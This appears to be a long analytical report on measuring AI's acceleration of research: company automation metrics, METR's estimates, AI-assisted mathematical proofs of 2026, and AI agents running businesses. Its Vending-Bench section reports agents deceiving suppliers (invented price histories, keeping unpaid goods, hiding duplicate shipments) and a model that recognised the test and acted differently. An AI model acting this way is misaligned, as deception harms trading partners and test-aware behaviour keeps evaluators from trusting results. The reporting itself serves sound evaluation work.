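OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the pieces of words that language models produce, which makes planning look like a small part of the work. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the code for the next project may take thousands of lines, so planning might be a tiny share of agents' output even if they made every decision. OpenAI's description of how it works is better evidence that people still do the planning. According to the company, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to expand a project. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement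 and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Evidence outside the agent logs also points to the growth in technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. This evidence doesn't rely on people estimating their own productivity, which is the main weakness of staff surveys, but it covers only one kind of work.

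OpenAI also counts how many workweeks people contribute to each area of research. Work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, which OpenAI attributes to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Such a change in priorities could be mistaken for automation if a company published only the time its researchers spend on each activity.

### How often the agents succeed

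The November report also includes estimates of how often agents finish a delegated task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. An average over all tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers hand over.

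The whole increase in success rate that OpenAI reported for two- to four-hour tasks could in principle come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. For example, agents might succeed at 70% of one kind of three-hour task and 10% of another, and never improve. If 22% of delegated tasks are the easier kind, the overall success rate is 0.22 × 70% + 0.78 × 10%, or about 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the easier kind grows to 60% of delegated tasks, the overall rate rises to 46%.

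The success rates could also understate how much the agents improved if the tasks within each time band became harder. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. It acknowledges that the choice of tasks may have changed and says the figures don't isolate the effect of better models. OpenAI could estimate that effect by giving the March and October models the same sample of past tasks.

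The time a person would need for each task is only an estimate. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the omitted tasks were mostly failures, the true success rates were lower. OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates may not be directly comparable.

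### Anthropic's shares of code and research

Anthropic has published two measures of how much of its work Claude does. The simpler one is Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. This share was more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

When Claude writes 80% of the code, the benefit can vary widely. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 and leave the other 80 to Claude, which would save a lot of time. Another might still write 100 lines and have Claude add 400 lines of tools that nobody needed. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. The measure is also close to its ceiling of 100%, so it can't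 rise much further, however much more work Claude takes on.

The second measure, which Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index, covers research as well as code. Anthropic proposed it in September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, together with measures of computing use and of how well people oversee agents. A Chinese technology site gives details of the method in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

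1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and what part AI played.
4. A separate Claude model rated the task on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads": it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

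The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at least at the level of collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous.

This index is less affected than OpenAI's success rates by which tasks people choose to delegate, because Anthropic sampled its research work as a whole instead of only the tasks given to agents. But Claude both described the work and rated it, so the same misunderstanding of what researchers do could affect both steps. The sample also depends on written records, so it may miss some decisions, such as when a researcher abandons an idea during a walk.

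The 26% at Anthropic and the 46% at OpenAI shouldn't be compared directly, because OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks its researchers delegated to agents. For example, if researchers delegated 30% of their two- to four-hour tasks and agents finished 46% of those alone, agents would complete about 14% of all such tasks. The real figure can't be calculated until OpenAI publishes the share of tasks its researchers delegate.

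### From activity to results

These records cover research inputs (spending and running time), activity (lines of code, experiments and finished tasks) and results (improvements in the AI produced). OpenAI's November report lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs", together with OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but of these only the index measures whether the models got better.

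Inputs and activity can grow a lot while progress hardly changes. Suppose a team has enough computing power for 20 large experiments a month. It used to write code for 40 ideas and test the best 20. With agents, it writes code for 400 ideas but can still test only 20. Agents' running time and the amount of code have increased sharply, but progress is faster only if the team now picks better ideas to test. If the extra ideas are mostly poor, or nobody has time to read them, the gain may be close to zero. A reader who replied to Kwa's calculation of uplift described something similar in product development, where ideas had become easier to test but good ones turned up about as often as before.

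The number of experiments is a slightly better sign than the amount of code, since each experiment uses scarce computing power. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the number might have risen even without help from agents.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, that implies the agents make the other six at least 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times as productive. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may be as unreliable as other self-reported estimates.

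METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closest to connecting the use of AI with results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Using Anthropic's version of the capability index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

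METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the increase above the old rate, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. The estimate does not come from a controlled experiment, and the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's researchers also already had some help from AI in the period used to measure the old rate, so the 1.7 figure is relative to that period, not to a world without AI.

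Even so, measured progress sped up far less than the growth in code would suggest. Over roughly a year, Anthropic's code output rose several times over and Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter, while the pace of measured progress about doubled. That is still a large change for the field's leading company.

METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR and Anthropic could therefore disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, even with access to much of the same internal evidence.

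Company records could also miss a sudden acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe a company in which AI does nearly all of the research, but one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. If that activity took 5% of the original working time, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20 times, however fast the AI becomes. Once AI can do that activity too, the cap disappears and computing power becomes the main constraint, but the automated share rises only from 95% to 100%. That is a smaller increase than the one Anthropic reported between February and August.

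## Counts of scientific and mathematical results

Company records cover AI research at only a few firms. If AI is speeding up science more widely, the effect should appear in what researchers elsewhere publish, prove and turn into products. But "a sharp gain in research output" can mean several things, and in 2026 some measures rose sharply while others barely changed.

### Four measures of research output

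| Measure | Baseline | Data source | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers posted | 368 a month in combinatorics in 2025 | arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before review | Days | AI makes papers cheap to write, whether or not they contain anything new |
| Problems solved from a list fixed in advance | Just under two a year on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 | The list's maintainers | Days for a computer-checked proof, otherwise months or years | Companies can aim at famous problems, and the easiest problems go first |
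| Research productivity | Halves about every 13 years in the US economy | Statistics on growth and research spending | Years | Progress can speed up without any rise in progress per dollar |
| Results in use, such as approved drugs | About 50 new drugs a year in the US | The Food and Drug Administration | Often ten years or more | Mostly reflects research from a decade earlier |

The first two baselines come from METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which looks for changes of pace in public records of discoveries up to August. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers in January 2026 and 743 in July. METR doesn't treat this increase as a measure of discovery, and the mathematician Daniel Litt gives reasons not to in *The End of Mathematics* (2026). Anyone can now ask an AI agent to pick conjectures, settle them and check the work, and Litt says some people produce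 several short papers a day this way. Three groups also produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, so a count of papers would include the same result three times.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, covered more fields and compared researchers' output before and after their abstracts began to show signs of AI writing. Output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on similar servers for biology and social science. Some of these researchers may have started using AI because they already had more to write up, so AI may not have caused the whole rise. The study also found that complex, polished prose, which used to be a sign of a stronger paper, was associated with weaker papers when AI had helped to write them. Editors therefore have more papers to judge and can no longer rely on polished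 prose as a sign of quality.

Research productivity is meant to measure progress itself. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) defines it as the growth that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady pace for decades, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. An acceleration caused by AI may not show up in this measure. If a laboratory that spends $100 million on staff adds $100 million of AI agents and makes discoveries twice as fast, its research productivity stays the same.

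### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the best test case because people can check a result completely, and many of its open problems have been public for decades. The main results of 2026 came in this order:

- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who described it as arguably the best-known problem in its field. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
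- In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that Claude Fable had found to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was a proposed test for whether a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify.
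- On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. It put the cost at under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.
- In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November.
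- On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.
- On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. He had worked on it with Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean.
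- On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, says computer scientists had worked on it since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions.
- On 4 December, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar (2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, describes how the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

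Lean has greatly shortened the delay in counting such results. Experts took about three years to accept Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified Alpöge's proof within a day, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
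2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

### Counting against a fixed list

Famous results could give a false picture of the field, because companies choose what to attempt and announce. A list of problems drawn up beforehand partly avoids this. Mathematicians resolved 13 problems on Green's list from 2019 to 2025. METR counted three more resolved in 2026 by mid-August, if half of a two-part problem counts as one. At the earlier rate, about 1.2 would be expected in that period, and three or more would occur by chance a little over 10% of the time. METR reasonably called the evidence from such lists weak.

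The autumn results strengthened the evidence. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by the start of 2026 only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, by Perelman. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two more announced solutions in 2026. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate of one in 25 years, the chance of two or more in a single year would be about 1 in 1,300. But the old rate is based on a single solution, and AI companies have an obvious reason to target problems this famous. Combining several lists of problems would also exaggerate the change, because the Riemann hypothesis is on three of the lists METR examined.

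Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems to provide a "denominator" for AI's mathematical results, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). The set has about 50 unsolved problems, graded by significance, and a program can check any proposed answer. In August, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving one of them, finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. It credited another to people, because one of the mathematicians said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone. It applied the label to several problems, and suggested counting them as AI solutions where an analysis requires a choice between human and AI. The count for AI is therefore one out of about 50, or several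 if the "human + AI" problems are included.

The list has also changed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the solution of a problem whose author had classed it as "Moderately Interesting". Epoch later decided that the problem wasn't notable enough and removed it. Removing a solved problem lowers the score, so anyone tracking the list should also keep the original version.

A newer test also holds the budget constant. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to settle them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra did best, settling two problems (3%). OpenAI's October release contained far more results, 372, but its success rate was also low. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the release covers about 9% of them. OpenAI considers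 63% of the results full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. Results with complete Lean proofs cover about 4%.

A low success rate can still produce many results if attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI paid about $1,100 to $11,000 per result including failures, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

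### Has the indicator been met in mathematics?

Mathematics has met the indicator if it is defined as the number of famous old problems solved in a year. The Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the smooth Poincaré conjecture were all settled within about two weeks, which ordinary variation in human research does not explain. Results on the fixed lists of problems suggest that AI can solve a more modest share of mathematics, though most of those results date from before the autumn.

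Some of the apparent rise in smaller results came from better literature searches. The website that tracks Erdős problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). AI then helped change the status of about 100 more in the months after October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI mostly helped by searching the literature, though in at least two cases it constructed an original proof with little human input. Finding existing proofs is useful, but they should be excluded from counts of new discoveries.

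It's less clear whether the new pace will last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions that raise productivity once, such as the light bulb, from those that make research itself more efficient, such as the microscope. They call the second kind "inventions of methods of invention" and find substantial evidence that generative AI is one. Either kind could cause a jump in solved problems in 2026. But if AI is mainly solving problems that were already within reach, the pace will slow once those run out. Tao (2026) worries about this. Anyone can make up new problems, but ones that lead to further insight are scarce, and he thinks mathematicians are using them up like a non-renewable resource.

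There is some evidence that the results also help produce new ones. One week after the unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. But Epoch AI observed in July that even AI's best contributions had so far applied known techniques rather than developing new theory.

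Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct application for any of the October results, including a very slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. He expects some of the ideas to become useful if people come to understand them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems and proofs are only by-products. By that standard, a proof in 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper adds little at first. This objection matters less for transformative AI, because AI systems might apply results that no person has understood.

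Not all other fields sped up along with mathematics. METR found a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 disclosed vulnerabilities by early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. However, across all software, reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while those known to have been exploited by attackers rose by only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so the second figure may catch up.

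METR found no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at about its usual rate of 50 rating points a year. A computer can easily check these improvements, so ease of checking can't be the whole reason that mathematics sped up. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to optimise algorithms, or that AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret.

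### The CRISPR-like enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports a challenge from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on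 its own?*

Depending on who is right, this could be a discovery by AI, a discovery by people who used AI to search, or a repeat of the Copenhagen team's earlier finding. If that team would have published six months later, AI brought the finding forward by six months, however hard the search was. The discovery was also incomplete, since nobody knew in early October what the enzymes did. A database search can find a promising stretch of DNA in hours, but biologists need laboratory experiments to learn its function, and they have no equivalent of Lean that could confirm it in a day.

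Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't determine who deserves credit for it. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. METR avoids this problem by mainly counting all discoveries, whoever made them. The total can show that a field has sped up, but not how much of the speedup is due to AI.

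### Jones's model of research with AI

Enzymes whose function is unknown are an example of a general limit on what AI can do for research, which Benjamin Jones models in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the gain in progress per dollar depends on the share of research tasks that AI and other machines do, how productive those machines are at the tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest (θ).

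Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with a productivity of 1. If θ is 1, progress is the ordinary average of the two, so it can grow without limit as one task improves. If θ is −1, Amdahl's law applies, and progress cannot exceed 2 while the second task stays at 1. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields, implies a θ of about −1 for the median field.

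About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If θ is −1 and all the tasks this third pays for became infinitely productive, progress per dollar would rise 2.25-fold, in two steps:

1. At the best division of the budget, tasks that take a third of the money also account for a third of the total delay. Removing it makes progress 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5, times as fast.
2. The laboratory no longer needs to spend anything on those tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the human ones. That multiplies progress by 1.5 again.

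If AI also takes over some of the human tasks, the maximum gain becomes

1 ÷ (⅔ρ)²

where ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum gain in progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones treats a tenfold gain as transformative. AI could reach it only by taking over slightly more than half of human tasks, however capable it was. If AI took over 80%, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them. Jones's example is AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures but did not by itself speed up drug design very much.

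These maximums also assume that AI can improve everything the non-labour third is spent on. If half of that third goes on microscopes, buildings and other things AI can't improve, the 2.25 falls to 1.44. The model keeps wages fixed, although a sudden demand for more laboratory staff would probably raise them. The gains are also only initial, and would shrink if ideas became harder to find as a field advanced.

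Pure mathematics consists almost entirely of thinking, so AI could eventually do nearly all of it. Drug development still requires people to test compounds in cells, animals and patients. The 2026 results in mathematics are therefore good evidence that AI can do difficult research, but much weaker evidence that medicine will soon speed up as much as mathematics.

### Defining "a decade of progress in a year"

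People often describe the expected effect of AI on science as a decade of progress in a year. For additive combinatorics and the neighbouring areas that Green's list covers, an exact version might be:

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Problems on the December 2025 edition of Green's list that anyone resolves, with or without AI; half of a two-part problem counts as 0.5 |
| Threshold | At least 19 in one calendar year |
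| Baseline | 13 in the seven years from 2019 to 2025, or 18.6 a decade |
| Source | Proofs first made public that year, excluding rediscoveries of older ones |
| Judge | Three specialists who don't work for an AI company; for a Lean proof, they check only that the formal statement matches the problem |
| Date | 31 December 2026, with a verdict six months later |

METR counted a total of 2.5 by mid-August. At the earlier rate, that progress would have taken about 16 months instead of seven and a half, so the pace had roughly doubled. Meeting the threshold of 19 would have required another 16.5 in the rest of the year. The count predates OpenAI's October release, so the judges would have to compare the 372 problems in that release with Green's list before giving a verdict.

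The threshold is unlikely to produce a false alarm, since 19 solutions in a year would be practically impossible at the old rate. The same rule would fail on the Millennium Prize Problems. One solution in 25 years is 0.4 per decade, so Perelman's proof, which didn't involve AI, would have counted as more than two decades of progress by itself. Green's list could be used for only a few years. It had 88 unsolved problems at the end of 2025, which would run out in less than five years at 19 a year, and the last ones would probably be the hardest.

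For drugs, the equivalent threshold would be about 500 American approvals in a year. Even if AI designed hundreds of excellent drugs in 2026, most would still be in trials in 2030, so approvals could stay below the threshold for years after drug discovery had sped up. An earlier sign would be the number of drugs that pass phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in patients. Most candidates fail at this stage.

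## AI systems in executive roles

Executive work is long and ambiguous, and a bad decision can lose a great deal of money before anyone notices, whereas a wrong proof does little harm. A company's owner would presumably give this work only to an AI system that had earned trust, so putting one in an executive role could indicate abilities that tests don't measure.

The more an owner could lose, the more they need to trust an AI before putting it in charge. Suppose that replacing a chief executive with AI would save a company $500,000 a year, and that one disastrous decision would cost it $20 million. The owner gains on average only if AI raises the yearly chance of such a disaster by less than 2.5 percentage points ($500,000 ÷ $20 million). Giving an AI control of a kiosk that holds $1,000 of stock takes hardly any trust.

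### Titles without authority

NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese video game company, announced in August 2022 that an AI system called Tang Yu would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company also described Tang Yu as a data hub and analytical tool that would support decisions, functions that ordinary business software also performs. The same year, the rum company Dictador appointed Mika, a robot built by Hanson Robotics, as its experimental chief executive. Mika helped find potential clients and choose artists for bottle designs, while human executives made the major decisions.

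In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and put it in charge of public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on government tenders and free them of corruption. Diella had started as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained accountable for its actions.

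Tang Yu and Mika received their titles before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A milestone worded "an AI system becomes chief executive of a company" would therefore have been met before today's AI agents existed, much as Racter's book came decades before language models. Large firms have been more careful with titles. International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board in 2024.

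### Legal limits

Company law restricts who can hold some of these posts. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Companies can fill the other seats, but an AI system can't because it isn't a legal person.

Neither rule stops a human board from following an AI system's advice on every question. The directors would still be legally responsible, and UK directors must exercise independent judgement, so a director who approved everything unread could breach that duty. But a firm could still have an entirely human board while AI made most of its decisions, or appoint an AI "chief executive" that decided nothing. To assess how far firms trust AI, an observer should therefore measure the system's decision authority and ignore its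 title.

### Measuring decision authority

Chan and colleagues propose two metrics of this kind for AI companies, and both would work elsewhere with small changes. One is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or how to divide computing power between teams. For each decision, staff record what AI contributed, such as drafting a memo, supplying the options people chose from, or making a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes. Staff also rate how crucial AI was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add these questions to the forms it already uses to approve major decisions.

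The other metric is a permission list, which sets out how much human review an AI system needs for each kind of action. An AI company would list actions such as changing production code or releasing a model. A retailer might list changing a price, signing a supplier and closing a branch.

The practice recorded in the survey can differ from the policy in the list. For example, the list might require a manager to approve every large purchase, while the survey shows that managers accept the AI's choice unchanged 99 times in 100. This could be because the AI chooses well or because the managers have stopped reading its recommendations. An auditor could find out by mixing deliberately bad recommendations with real ones and counting how many the managers reject. Survey answers may also be biased. Chan and colleagues think researchers might understate AI's part in decisions to protect their reputations,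 whereas a company that sells AI agents has a reason to overstate it.

Cotra suggests a figure for software that is easier to collect. According to Mogensen and Stockton, she would ask companies what share of their code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. When AI does both, people have largely handed over the decision to accept the code, which a human reviewer would otherwise make. Separate figures for writing and reviewing aren't enough to calculate this share. If AI writes 80% of changes and reviews 50%, it does both for between 30% and 50% of them. Companies should also report the share separately for their most important systems, because many minor changes, such as spelling corrections, could otherwise obscure who approves changes to systems like payroll.

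### A graded definition

Cotra also wants to know how much higher-level authority AI systems receive in practice. The scale below is one way to grade this in any kind of business.

| | Level 1: shopkeeper | Level 2: manager | Level 3: executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made without approval | Prices and stock | Also spending within a budget, and hiring if there are staff | Also the budget itself and strategy |
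| Money the system can commit in a year | $10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Time in the role | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Important decisions that people reverse, correct or have to prompt | At most 20% | At most 5% | At most 2% |
| Results | Covers all costs, including the cost of running the AI | At least the median for similar businesses run by people | At least that median in each of three years |

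A system's overall level is the lowest level it reaches on any row. If the rows were averaged, an agent running a kiosk could make up for having no control over money by staying in the job for three years. The thresholds are arbitrary, but two observers with the same records should assign the same level. The percentages would be more useful if firms also recorded how often people overrule human managers, who also have some of their decisions rejected.

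The full milestone could then be reached when ten unrelated firms, none of which sells AI, each have a system at level 3. The threshold is ten firms so that a fluke at one of them would not be enough to meet it.

### Vending-Bench

Most of the field evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. It began with *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some of these ended in loops of irrelevant messages from which the model rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when a model's working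 memory filled up, so a bigger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

A harder version lasts for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end. These are some of the scores from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September:

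| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The last column compares each balance with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That figure does not come from people playing the full year.

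Some of the money came from cheating. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real company could face lawsuits or worse for this, so profits made this way shouldn't count as good results on the scale above.

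Claude Fable 5.2 had one of the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index but came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recognised the test and recalled details from the published paper, including how the simulation sets demand. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. Its suspicion was partly justified, because Andon Labs had said publicly that suppliers in the test might cheat or go bankrupt. But a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently with a real shop, so the score may not reliably predict how well it would run one.

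### Project Vend

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products and prices, decided when to reorder, and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and played the part of the wholesaler.

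The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

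Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. It still thought AI middle managers were plausible before long, because better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff.

Anthropic then moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now keep customer records and see what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this second phase, notes that Claudius still could not pay for things itself, so it always had to check with a person before buying. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy weekly losses in April and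 May, followed by steady profits from October.

Anthropic had also given Claudius an AI boss, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and its approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all the revenue from the sale. In one motivational message, Cash misstated the remaining gap to its quarterly sales target by about $64. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence".

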